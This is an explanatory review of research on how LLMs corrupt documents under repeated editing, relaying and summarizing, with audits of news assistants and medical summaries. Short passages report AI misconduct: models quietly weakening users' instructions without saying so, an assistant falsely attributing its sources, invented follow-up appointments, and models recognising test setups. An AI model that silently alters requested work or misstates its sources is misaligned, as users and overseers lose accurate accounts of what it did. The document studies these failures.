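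The count can misclassify deletion as corruption. If a model drops one entry and invents another, the total stays the same and the whole loss counts as corruption. In a second analysis, which labeled individual failures by type, deletions made up 28–43% of failures across all the models. The difference between strong and weak models is much smaller by this measure, though it reflects the number of failures, not the amount of content lost. Corruption outweighs deletion in the strongest models by both measures.

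Longer documents fared worse, and the gap grew with each edit. The researchers cut documents from five domains to six lengths and tested them with GPT-5.4:

| Document length | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.1 | 79.0 |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

With only one document per domain, the individual scores are imprecise. For example, the 6,000-token versions scored 98.7 after two interactions, higher than the 1,000-token versions. The trend is much clearer after 20 interactions. Irrelevant files had a similar delayed effect. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and 6.3 points after 20.

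Laban and colleagues also tested nine image models on six photographs, with edits such as turning leaves to autumn colors and back. The best score was 63.2 after two interactions and 30.4 after 20. These scores are not comparable with those for text because they measure similarity of structure, color and individual pixels. A slightly different tree would lower the score even if the picture still showed the same thing.

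### Whether the models did the edits

A model that leaves the document unchanged gets a perfect score, so the researchers checked whether the models had attempted the edits. They gave GPT-5.4 the instruction, input and output for 12,409 steps, drawn from all the models and five ranges of scores. It classified 93.8% of the steps as full or partial attempts and 3.0% as unchanged, empty or unrelated to the task.

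Refusals and skipped work were not the main cause of low scores. Even in round trips that scored below 20, 82.3% of steps were full or partial attempts. In another 8%, earlier errors had made the instruction impossible to carry out, for example by removing the relevant part of the document.

Partial attempts are more of a concern. They made up 16.7% of all steps and 9.5% of the steps in round trips that scored at least 98. A model that regroups only half a ledger has less to undo, so its score will probably overstate how well it can do the full task. The true losses may therefore be somewhat larger than published.

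The judge assessed only whether the model tried to make the edit, not whether the result was right. Because of this check, few high scores probably came from models that did nothing, but it would not catch an error like the swapped names. Laban and colleagues accept this limit and say the score measures how well content survives repeated editing, not the quality of each edit.

### Comparing the parsers with general measures

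Writing 52 parsers takes far more work than running an existing similarity measure. To see whether the effort was necessary, the researchers applied eight general measures to 9,851 returned documents and compared the results with the parsers' scores. They also looked separately at documents that were 80–120% as long as the original. These are the hard cases, because outside that range you can often detect the damage from length alone.

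GPT-5.4, acting as an LLM judge, matched the parsers' scores most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.63 overall and 0.47 on the hard cases. A version of ROUGE was almost as good overall, at 0.62. BERTScore was the worst, at 0.41 overall and 0.28 on the hard cases, probably because it could process only the first 512 tokens of each document.

Word and character comparisons gave low scores to documents with harmless changes of wording or layout, while embeddings and LLM judges gave high scores to documents that looked similar to the original but contained serious errors. Most of the damage done by strong models consists of such errors, so an LLM judge is a risky substitute in a round-trip test.

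However, the comparison treats the parsers' scores as correct. Some of the disagreement may come from decisions built into the parsers, such as giving a recipe's tips half the weight of its ingredients. An altered allergy warning in the tips could matter more than a change to any ingredient. Human ratings of the same documents would show how much of the disagreement comes from the general measures.

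### Tools and newer models

In the main experiment, the LLMs had to write out every edited document in full. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python code. All four did worse with the tools, scoring about 6 points lower on average after 20 interactions. GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3.

The programmer Simon Willison disputed this result in a Hacker News discussion of the paper, *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. He argued that writing a whole file with a tool still requires the model to reproduce all the text, whereas modern coding agents have commands that replace or insert a single passage. The models could have made such changes by running Python code, but GPT-5.4 used code alone in 45% of tasks and wrote files itself in most of the others. The experiment shows that basic tools are not enough, but it does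 not show how much specialized ones would help.

*RevGuard* (2026) describes an editing tool that ties permission for each edit to one version of the document and a preview of the exact result, which prevents an LLM from overwriting a colleague's recent changes. In a stress test, edits made under these rules introduced none of the tested faults, while less precise patches introduced more than 100 in each test package. The result across all conditions is inconclusive because one setup failed. The test also used different documents from DELEGATE-52 and no round trips, so it does not show how much the tool would improve a DELEGATE-52 score. Limiting where an LLM can write would probably help least with edits that reorganize the whole document, which were among the hardest.

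Microsoft, where all three researchers work, later published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and diagnostic tool, not a measure of overall ability, task success or benefit to users. The test has little human checking between steps, and its tools are not typical of commercial products. Microsoft says such products can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialized software, but gives no figures.

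Half the interactions in the test exist only to reverse the other half, so the 25% loss does not imply that someone who asks an LLM for 20 edits will lose a quarter of the document. A person who reviews each edit could also catch a large failure before it affects the next step. But the test does represent people who delegate a series of edits and check little. Verification steps help these people only if the product includes such steps and the steps work.

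The scores are also an outdated guide to current systems. The newest model tested, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026. It scored 71.5, while a version of GPT-4o 16 months older scored 14.7, so newer models may do considerably better.

Newer models would also need a new compliance check. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms or writing a staff policy. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or changed the instructions without saying so in 42.8% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with an average of 5.8% for the other 13 models. The tasks were mostly requests for new text, so the rates may differ for reversible edits. But a model that quietly made a smaller change than the user requested would have less to reverse, and so could get a higher round-trip score.

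## Chains of repeated processing

A chain is a series of transformations in which each output becomes the source for the next. It resembles the children's game of telephone, in which players whisper a message from one to the next and compare the last version with the first. For example, one AI system can summarize a news report, another can translate the summary, and a chatbot can answer a question from the translation.

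Processing a text repeatedly shows how errors combine, which a single-step test can't. Errors may accumulate until almost nothing of the source remains, or level off once the text has lost everything the system tends to remove. They may also pull different texts toward a common form, for instance by making cautious claims bolder and bold claims more cautious. Repetition can reveal a bias too small to detect in one step. Unlike a round trip, a chain doesn't require reversing the transformation, so it works for summaries too.

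### Survival curves and loss per step

A survival curve plots S(t), the share of the source's facts that remain after t steps. The half-life is the number of steps after which half of them remain. The loss per step is the share of the remaining facts that a step removes:

loss at step t = 1 − S(t) / S(t − 1)

If every step removes 2% of the facts it receives, the fraction remaining after t steps, S(t), is 0.98 to the power t. After 20 steps this is 0.67, so a third of the facts are gone. Adding up 20 losses of 2% would give 40%, which is too high because each later step removes 2% of a smaller number of facts. The half-life is 34 steps, and 13% of the facts remain after 100.

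Real curves usually depart from this pattern because some facts are more fragile than others. Suppose a system always keeps five of the ten facts in the pharmacy notice and has a 50% chance of dropping each of the others at every step. On average, 75% of the facts remain after one step and 52% after five, and the share never falls below 50%. The loss per step shrinks from 25 percentage points to almost nothing, although the system behaves the same way throughout.

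The first step in a chain can differ from the rest because it converts a person's writing into the model's style, while later steps receive text already in that style. Losses can also be concentrated in a few steps. In the DELEGATE-52 relays, a few large failures caused most of the damage. An average over many chains would show a smooth decline even if each chain lost most of its facts in a single step.

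### Repeated translation

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had LLMs translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 news articles, 150 book summaries and 150 film scripts, each 100–200 words long. After each round trip, they calculated a FActScore with the original text as the reference.

One article reported that a lorry driver had been fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After two rounds of translation into Thai and back, the story was still mostly right. After ten rounds, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000 because a large rock fell off it. After 100, it was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation following a collision with a rock and an explosion.

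The table gives the average slope of the FActScore for the news articles. A more negative slope means a faster loss of accuracy.

| Model | French | German | Dutch | Vietnamese | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.004 | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.008 | −0.011 | −0.018 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.007 | −0.011 | −0.011 | −0.027 | −0.024 | −0.038 |

Mohamed and colleagues expected languages that resemble English to do best, and French, German and Dutch did. They suggest that the models had seen less text in some languages during training. This fits the results better than a difference in alphabet, since Vietnamese also uses Latin letters and Mistral did worse with it than with Chinese.

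The slopes are useful for comparing languages, but the score cannot keep falling at a constant rate. At 0.038 per loop, a score of 1 would reach zero by the 27th loop. In chains that mixed several languages and models, the score fell to 0.05–0.08 after ten loops and was still 0.04 after 100. The published slopes therefore seem to reflect mainly the early loops.

The mixed chains also leave it unclear whether variety itself does harm. The decline was fastest in chains with four languages besides English, but each loop in those chains had five translations, compared with three in chains with two languages besides English. The extra translations could explain the difference. Adding a third model, Gemma 2 9B, slowed the decline slightly.

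Lowering the temperature and using a stricter prompt both reduced the damage in smaller tests with 30 news articles. At a temperature close to zero, Llama's score fell slightly in the first two loops through French and then stayed stable, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. This is probably because a model with almost no randomness gives the same translation whenever it receives the same text, so once a text comes back from a loop unchanged, later loops won't change it either. A prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail also preserved more facts than a simple request to translate.

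These results are a poor guide to current systems because all three models date from 2024 or earlier and have only seven to nine billion parameters. Mohamed and colleagues left larger models to future work.

### Which facts survive

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and a task in which the model chose what to pass on. At every step, the model received a text with the instruction "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." Each step was a new session with no memory of earlier ones. The chain started with an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The researchers tracked 26 facts from the article and ran the 100-step chain 100 times.

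On average, 8.8 of the 26 facts (34%) survived. The chains lost about two-thirds of the facts in the first 20 steps and then leveled off, so a constant rate of loss would be misleading. A rate of 5.3% per step gives the right number after 20 steps but would leave only about a tenth of one fact after 100. Averaging the loss over all 100 steps gives a rate of 1.1% per step, which would leave 21 facts after 20 steps, more than twice the real number.

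The kinds of fact disappeared at very different rates:

| Kind of fact | Examples | Half-life in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Places, organizations, sums of money, quantities | Riverside, the City Council, $4.7 million | Over 100 |
| Votes, dates, people | A 6–3 vote, September 2026, Susan Park | 7–57 |
| Percentages, claims, hedges, quotations, durations | 62% support, "likely to increase", two years | 1–3 |

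The final texts still named the city and the project but had lost most of the evidence and disagreement. Hedges had a half-life of only one step, from which Ghafouri and Ferrara infer that the chain also inflates certainty. But the claims they tracked had the same half-life. If the councilman's warning about the budget disappeared along with its "likely", the text lost the warning but did not state it with more certainty. A list of surviving facts is not enough to tell whether a hedge disappeared with its claim or the claim remained without it.

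The final texts were still clearly about the same subject as the article, with an embedding similarity of about 0.78, so a tester who relied on embeddings could easily underestimate the loss. Because the final texts averaged only about 50 words, they contained more of the tracked facts per 100 words (18) than the article did (13). Nobody checked them for false statements, so the study measured coverage but not precision, which Mohamed and colleagues measured.

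Running the chain 100 times makes the averages reliable for this article and this model, but does not show how much they would vary for other articles. Some categories contain only one fact. "Places" contains only "Riverside", so its half-life, the longest of any category, reflects only how well the chains kept that name. The order of the categories might be different for an article in which the location mattered less.

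### Convergence toward a common form

A flat survival curve shows that a chain has stopped losing facts, but testing whether chains make texts more alike requires starting with different texts. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short passage about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from one full of phrases such as "might be considered" to one that called weight loss a "biological certainty". They ran each version through 100 chains and rated the results from 0 (heavily hedged) to 10 (absolutely certain).

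The ten versions started with scores between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, their averages were all around 4.4 and within 0.6 points of one another. The four most hedged versions gained 0.5–1.8 points, and the five most assertive ones lost 1.3–2.6. The assertive versions still averaged slightly higher than the hedged ones, at 4.54 compared with 4.29.

Ghafouri and Ferrara describe 4.4 as a default level of certainty that AI systems impose on any text. However, all ten versions were about the same question. The model had probably learned an assessment of the evidence on sweeteners in training, and it may have moved each version toward the level of certainty which that assessment supported. The case for a general default would be much stronger if a well-established fact and a wild speculation, tested in the same way, also ended near 4.4.

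Differences of opinion also tended to disappear. Another source text presented three views on how organizations should handle personal data. After 100 steps, the average number of views remaining was 0.91, and the share of texts acknowledging that every approach has drawbacks had fallen from 100% to 59%. The texts increasingly presented the issue as a framework with principles or pillars rather than as a disagreement between people. The average number of views may be somewhat too low, because a view counted as present only if the text contained at least two of its keywords.

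When four arguments about a policy shared one text, the stronger ones (those that people think of most readily) kept 25% of their key terms and the weaker ones kept 14%. The gap mostly disappeared when each argument went through its own chain, so the weaker arguments lost more terms mainly because they competed with the stronger ones for space. Arguments for and against the policies survived equally well.

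Some emotions were preserved better than others. The researchers wrote posts about changing jobs, each expressing a different emotion, and had an LLM judge identify the main emotion after 100 processing steps. Anxiety, anger and joy were still recognizable in 89–96% of cases, hope in 32% and disgust in only 4%. Most of the posts that had expressed disgust now expressed hope.

### Convergence or rising certainty

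The movement toward moderate certainty seems to conflict with Belem and colleagues' results, in which radiology sentences kept gaining certainty over five paraphrases. The two experiments differed in their texts, tasks, measures, models and chain lengths.

The choice of texts could explain much of the conflict. The researchers had selected half of the radiology sentences for containing words such as "suggests". The hedged sweetener passages also became more certain. The decreases in certainty came from the assertive passages, whose language ("undeniably superior", "irrefutable fact") rarely appears in a radiology report. A process that moves all text toward a moderate level of certainty would make most hedged sentences more certain.

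Belem and colleagues counted shifts, while Ghafouri and Ferrara reported the average size of the change. A count for the sweetener passages would show about as many downward shifts as upward ones, because the researchers wrote similar numbers of hedged and assertive versions. Ghafouri and Ferrara also rated certainty only at every tenth step, so their results don't show what happened during the first five steps, the full length of the radiology chains.

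The task probably matters too, though its effect is harder to predict. A paraphrase should keep every claim, so if it loses a hedge, the claim remains but sounds more certain. A model that shares only "the important parts" can drop a doubtful claim. The starting text is probably the main cause, but confirming this would require running hedged and definite sentences from the same field through both tasks and scoring the results with both measures.

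### What readers notice

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested how the changes affect people. In each of five experiments, about 200 participants read either the original texts or versions that had been through 100 steps and then a final step that prepared them for a human reader.

People who read the original library article answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, while those who read the processed version answered 42% correctly. After the chain, 88% of readers knew how many residents supported the project and 78% knew its cost, but only 2% knew how many jobs it would create and 1% could identify the councilman who opposed it. The categories in the survival table hide such differences, since percentages as a group had a half-life of at most three steps.

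Processing made the sweetener passages more credible to readers. On a seven-point scale, the hedged passage rose from 3.8 to 4.4 in credibility and the assertive passage rose from 3.4 to 4.3. Readers also found the level of confidence in both passages more appropriate, but they were no more willing to use sweeteners.

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that AI chains make texts more authoritative but less informative. However, the recall and credibility results come from different texts, so the study does not show that any reader trusted a text more while learning less from it. The original sweetener passages were also deliberately extreme, and readers may have preferred the processed versions because those no longer sounded evasive or fanatical. If so, an ordinary, well-written article might gain nothing from processing.

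In the other experiments, readers often noticed that something was missing, though they could not know which facts had disappeared. They rated the processed library article as less informative than the original (2.9 against 3.5). Their rating of how fairly a text about a controversial campus speaker presented both sides fell from 6.5 to 4.5, and they found the emotional posts much less genuine after processing.

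### Instructions and capability

A strong model can pass on almost every fact when instructed to. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, wrote task briefings that each contained 12 invented facts, such as who was responsible for a job and when it was due. An LLM had to reissue the complete briefing six times, each time seeing only the previous version. A separate grader then answered 12 questions from the result.

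With a strong model, at least 97.3% of answers were still correct after six steps in each of the five formats tested, which included free prose and structured data. Instructing the model to convey every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly produced a perfect score. Having the model analyze the briefing at each step before passing it on made the messages 24–53% longer but hardly changed their accuracy.

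A weak model with 1.5 billion parameters kept only 61–82% of the facts after six steps, depending on the format. When instructed to copy details exactly, it kept 96% after the first step and 82% after the sixth. With a JSON format of six fixed fields, it kept 80% after the first step but lost fewer than five points over the rest of the chain. A single-step test would have ranked JSON fourth of the five formats, but it came second after six steps.

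Zeng concludes that passing text along causes a collapse only if the model is weak or the task transforms the content. The library result fits this, because the instruction to share only the important parts permits omissions, and each step applied it again to what the previous step had kept. Dropping the day of the announcement may be reasonable in a summary, but after 100 such choices, nobody has selected the remaining details by looking at the whole article.

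Zeng's chains were short and the briefings came from templates, so natural prose may be harder to preserve. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested a harder task than copying a list of facts. AI agents (LLMs that carry out tasks over many steps) had to work out the knowledge themselves before writing it down for their successors. All six models tested lost some of it in the handoff, so good results at copying facts do not guarantee good results at explaining a discovery.

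Other evidence suggests that instructions matter. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of experiments that use LLMs to simulate human societies, repeated an earlier telephone game that used a prompt instructing each agent to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". The researchers ran 20 texts through 15 agents, with five chains per text. Without the request for accuracy, similarity to the original text fell by about 0.011 more per step. If that difference was constant, it would add up to roughly 0.16 over the whole chain.

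The researchers describe the earlier study's accurate chains as an artifact of its prompt. That objection is fair for research on how rumors spread among people, but for someone building an AI pipeline, the same result is evidence that a few words in the prompt can preserve more of the content. The test used GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the size of the effect may differ for current models. It measured only the similarity of embeddings, not whether individual facts survived.

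A change of audience can affect a text's tone more than a long chain of processing. After 100 steps, 96% of Ghafouri and Ferrara's anxious posts still read as anxious. When the model was then told to share the text with a human reader, the figure fell to 27% in one step, and more than half of the posts became hopeful. The same final step barely changed the number of surviving facts in the library article, which went from 8.7 to 8.8, because the model had no way to recover the missing ones.

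Later steps usually cannot correct an error. Zeng replaced one person's name with a plausible wrong one halfway through the weak model's chains. The wrong name was still there three steps later in 83–100% of cases, depending on the format. Nothing else in the message revealed the right name, so later steps could not have restored it. The error did not noticeably damage the other facts.

### Outputs that return as sources

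In the chains above, each step receives only the previous output. Online, AI-written articles mix with other material, and later writers may read both. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) simulated this with two LLM writers that produced short articles over five rounds. Each writer received 12 texts per round. Six gave a false version of a fact, two gave the correct version, and two provided context. From the third round on, the remaining two were either the previous round's articles or outside texts with the same space limit. Comparing the two conditions isolates the effect of returning the generated articles.

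The experiment covered 12 facts and four LLMs. By the final round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles when generated articles were fed back into the process and in 85 of 96 when they were not. But the number of articles that endorsed the claim fell from 22 to 14, as articles increasingly attributed it to others or left the dispute unresolved. For example, one false claim placed a NASA briefing in Houston instead of Washington. When generated articles were fed back, all eight final articles on this subject mentioned Houston without endorsing or rejecting it.

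A claim-by-claim check would pass a sentence such as "Most community posts place the event in Houston", because the sources support it. However, the next writer could still pick up the wrong location from that sentence and repeat it. Liu therefore recommends recording whether an article contains a false claim separately from whether it endorses or rejects that claim.

The increase in false claims may not hold across models. One model, Kimi K2.6, accounted for six of the seven additional articles, and two of the other three models showed no change. A second LLM annotator also found an overall increase, from 79 articles to 84, again due to Kimi. Because the false version outnumbered the correct one three to one in the outside material, most articles contained the error even without recirculation, which left little room for an increase.

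Liu also tried removing the false detail from returning articles, for example by changing "Houston" to "one location". In the first of two samples, 35 of 48 new articles contained the false claim without rejecting it when the detail remained, and 36 did when Liu had removed it. In the second sample, 36 did in both cases. The outside texts still contained the detail, so the writers could pick it up again. Editing AI-written articles may therefore achieve little while the original falsehood still circulates.

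### How closely the chains resemble real use

None of these studies measured how many AI steps real texts go through, but 100 steps with the same instruction must be rare. The end of such a chain is most useful for showing the direction of a bias. The early steps are more relevant to ordinary use, and much of the loss occurs there. In the library article, half of the hedges and claims were gone after one step.

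Real chains also combine different tasks. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu, 2025) describes senders who use an LLM to expand brief notes into long messages, which recipients then summarize with another LLM, but it doesn't measure how common this is. Such a chain could behave differently from repeated summarizing, because the expansion might add a claim that then appears in the summary as a main point.

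The closest real counterpart to the artificial chains may be an AI agent working on a long task. To save space, the agent replaces its working history with a summary, and later summarizes that summary along with newer material. The model and the instruction stay the same, as in the experiments. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* distinguishes the information lost when an agent compresses the evidence once from the further loss when it compresses an existing summary. Developers could avoid the second kind of loss by making each new summary from the original records.

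Experiments with artificial chains may overstate the damage that occurs in systems where later steps can consult the source. A translator who receives a doubtful summary can open the original article, and an agent can reread a file. The experiments by Mohamed and colleagues, Ghafouri and Ferrara, and Zeng did not allow this, and they had no human editor to catch errors such as a lorry becoming a bus.

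*The PIMMUR Principles* raises a further doubt about realism. When the researchers showed six recent LLMs the instructions from 576 simulations of social behavior, the models correctly identified the experiment 65.2% of the time. A model that recognizes a telephone game might distort the message because that is what happens in telephone games. The researchers criticize only studies that draw conclusions about people, but this recognition could also affect measurements of AI pipelines.

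Developers can avoid most of these problems by testing the chain they use, with its own prompts, models and typical number of steps. If later steps can consult the source in practice, they should be able to do so in the test. Checking the facts after every step would show which step needs fixing.

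## Human audits of deployed systems

In an audit, people read the output of a working AI product and record its errors. Most of the laboratory tests described so far gave a model a chosen text and a known prompt. A product may also search for its own sources, shorten them to fit the model, and add instructions that the user never sees. Each of these steps can distort or lose facts, and an audit covers them all.

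### How to build an audit

Auditors first need a sample of outputs. They can collect outputs that real users received, or pose as users and ask the product their own questions. Collected outputs reflect real use but often contain private information. Asking their own questions lets auditors test several products in the same way, but the error rate then depends on the questions they choose.

Readers who know the subject check each output. They need an error scheme, which is a list of error types with definitions and examples. Without one, two readers could count the same error differently. If a summary of a pharmacy notice gives the wrong refund deadline, one reader might record a contradiction, and the other both an invented date and a missing one.

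Severity grades keep trivial errors from counting as much as dangerous ones. The scheme should define each grade by an error's consequences, such as whether it could mislead a reader about something important.

At least two readers should check some of the same outputs without seeing each other's marks, because their agreement shows how much the error rate depends on who is reading. Agreement seems to be higher on whether a fact is present than on whether its absence matters. Lin and colleagues had two clinicians judge how fully hospital summaries reflected 300 sentences from patient records, and their weighted kappa was 0.65. In the same team's review of candidate omissions, the published counts imply a kappa of only 0.4–0.5.

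### The unit counted

Suppose auditors read ten summaries, each containing 20 claims, and find eight wrong claims. The error rate per claim is 8/200, or 4%. The share of summaries with an error is 80% if the wrong claims are in eight different summaries, and 10% if they are all in one.

When every claim has the same independent chance p of being wrong, the share of documents with at least one error is

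1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where n is the number of claims per document. If 4% of claims are wrong, 18% of five-claim documents contain an error, as do 56% of 20-claim documents and 87% of 50-claim documents. A rate per claim is better for comparing systems that write at different lengths. A rate per document is more useful to someone who has to decide whether to check every output.

A rate per claim leaves out omissions, so auditors also need to report coverage or count the documents that have at least one omission.

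### News answers from AI assistants

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one.

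The journalists used five criteria:

- Accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotations.
- Sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources supported the claims.
- Whether the answer separated opinion from fact.
- Editorializing, meaning whether the assistant added a viewpoint that was not in the source.
- Whether the answer gave enough context for a non-expert.

For each criterion, an answer could have no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

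Of the answers, 45% had at least one significant issue and 81% had an issue of some kind. Significant sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, accuracy problems 20% and missing context 14%. Opinion presented as fact and editorializing each affected 6%. Because these figures total 77%, many of the answers with significant issues failed on more than one criterion.

The table gives the percentage of each assistant's answers that had significant issues. Factual accuracy here excludes quotations, and the quotation column covers only answers that contained a direct quotation.

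| Assistant | Any issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 | 14 | 20 | 13 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 18 | 4 | 23 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | 20 | 11 | 10 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 16 | 11 | 10 |

Gemini had by far the worst overall rate but the lowest rate of factual errors, not counting quotations. Its poor overall rate mostly reflects sourcing problems. It gave no direct link to a source in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made a false or unverifiable claim about where its information came from, such as "according to Radio France" beside a link to a different publisher. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4% of answers.

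The audit's prompts may have caused part of this problem. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and BBC/EBU suspect that Gemini complied by naming the broadcaster without using its articles. Few ordinary users would type such an instruction. BBC/EBU did not test the same questions without the instruction, so they can't confirm the cause. Leaving Gemini out would lower the overall rate from 45% to 34%.

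The accuracy ratings measure factuality, so they do not directly show how often the assistants distorted a source. But the journalists also recorded whether a significant factual error involved misreporting a cited article from their own organization. This happened in 288 of the 464 answers with such errors, or about 11% of all answers. The share of answers that distorted any source is probably higher, because this figure leaves out articles from other publishers.

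Some of the errors would pass a faithfulness check. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The source may well have supported the claim, but it was almost 20 years old. A laboratory test that supplies the source would miss this kind of error, because the system doesn't choose the source itself.

A claim-by-claim check could also miss an altered quotation. Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", but the words in the BBC's article were "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". A checker would probably accept the altered version because the meaning is similar, even though she did not say those words.

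### How far the news rates generalize

The rates depend heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing issues, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The auditors neither chose questions for their difficulty nor weighted them by how often people ask them, so the 45% is a rate for these 30 questions, not for all the news questions people ask.

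The share of answers with a significant issue also varied widely between broadcasters, from 26% to 67% across sets of about 120 answers, each from one broadcaster in one language. If the true rate were 45% everywhere, the rate in a sample of this size would usually fall within about nine points of that. The assistants may be worse in some languages, or some journalists may be stricter. The design can't separate these explanations, because each broadcaster rated only the answers to its own prompts. Having several broadcasters rate the same answers would show how much their standards differed.

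The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. The journalists did not know which assistant they were judging, but they knew that every answer came from an AI system. Including some human-written answers would have shown how often the same journalists found significant issues in human work.

### Newer versions and later audits

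BBC/EBU compared the BBC's results with those from a similar audit the BBC ran in December 2024. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

Two changes in method make the improvement harder to interpret. The auditors had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably contained fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. This would make the second round easier. But the second round also switched three assistants from paid to free versions, which could have made its results worse.

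The 2025 results are now old, dating from when ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran Gemini 2.5 Flash. People still cite the results, for example in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026). Newer audits cover different questions and products, so they can't show whether the 45% figure has changed.

One of these audits shows why a single answer per question may not be enough. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, partly to check their consistency over time. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and one abandoned a coherent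 answer it had given before, so its result in an audit that asked only once could have depended on the day.

Full Fact also found errors of scope. Some rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and several chatbots presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

BBC/EBU left out the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results because they often did not appear for current news questions. A later test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, included AI search summaries. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked the test's false stories, which were spread by China, Iran and Russia, while the summaries did worse. The test measured resistance to propaganda, not accuracy on ordinary news, but it is a reason not to assume that a chatbot's error rate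 also holds for search summaries.

### Summaries of medical records

The results of two medical studies seem to conflict on whether omissions or inventions are the main problem. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports 46 comments about missing information and only five about hallucinated or wrong information. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) reports omissions in 47% of GPT-4's summaries and hallucinations in 42%. Neither study examined summaries that doctors were using to treat patients, but the first tested a commercial product on recent records before a hospital system introduced it.

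That product was a summarizing tool from Epic, a medical records software company. Ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tried it in August and September 2024. They had to rate each of 208 summaries as positive or negative, and they added optional comments on 147. Two reviewers sorted the comments by type. Besides the 46 about missing information, they counted 71 favorable comments, 27 about technical limits, 20 about confusing content and 17 about irrelevant content. The reviewers' kappa of 0.64 measures their agreement on what the comments meant, not whether they would have found the same errors in the summaries.

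Williams and colleagues gave their readers a much stricter task. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo each wrote discharge summaries from 100 old emergency department notes. Two trainee emergency physicians independently checked ten aspects of every summary, such as allergies, test results and the treatment plan. In each, they looked for statements that contradicted the note (which the paper calls inaccuracies), unsupported additions (hallucinations) and omissions. They settled disagreements by discussion or with help from a senior physician.

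| | Kahl and colleagues | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Notes selected from a patient's record | One emergency department note |
| Output | Summary for a doctor reviewing the record | Discharge summary |
| Readers' task | Comment if they wished | Check ten aspects for three types of error |
| Unit | Comments | Summaries with at least one error |
| Omissions | 46 | 47% |
| Hallucinations | 5, including contradictions | 42%, with inaccuracies counted separately (10%) |

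The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap in hallucinations. A physician who knows what a summary should contain may notice a missing kidney transplant assessment, but is less likely to notice an invented, plausible follow-up appointment without searching the notes for it. Readers who only volunteer comments may therefore miss many invented details that a systematic check would find.

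The test itself also caused many of the hallucinations that Williams and colleagues found. To protect patients' privacy, the hospital had removed identifying details from the notes, along with some medical ones, and GPT-4 sometimes guessed at what was missing. These guesses account for 15 of the 48 hallucinations the paper categorizes, and they would not occur with complete notes.

Another 24 hallucinations concerned follow-up care or advice about when to return to hospital. Discharge summaries normally include such advice, so asking for one may have led GPT-4 to add it. The advice was often appropriate, but it was not in the note. Excluding these cases and the filled gaps would raise the share of error-free summaries from 33% to 47%. But excluding the follow-up cases seems too generous, because GPT-4 also reported specialist appointments that nobody had arranged. A patient's family doctor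 could rely on such a statement and fail to make a referral.

The Epic tool sometimes omitted more because its input and output together could not exceed 8,192 tokens, so it summarized only a few of the selected notes. One physician commented that the limit had restricted a summary to two notes. Kahl and colleagues counted such comments under technical limits, not among the 46 comments about missing information. Tests with short documents would not have revealed this problem. Current models accept far longer inputs, so the problem should be less common in newer tools.

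The tool also used the same prompt for every department, although emergency physicians and family doctors look for different information. Kahl and colleagues think this contributed to the omissions, but they could not measure how much because the physicians did not compare summaries made with different prompts.

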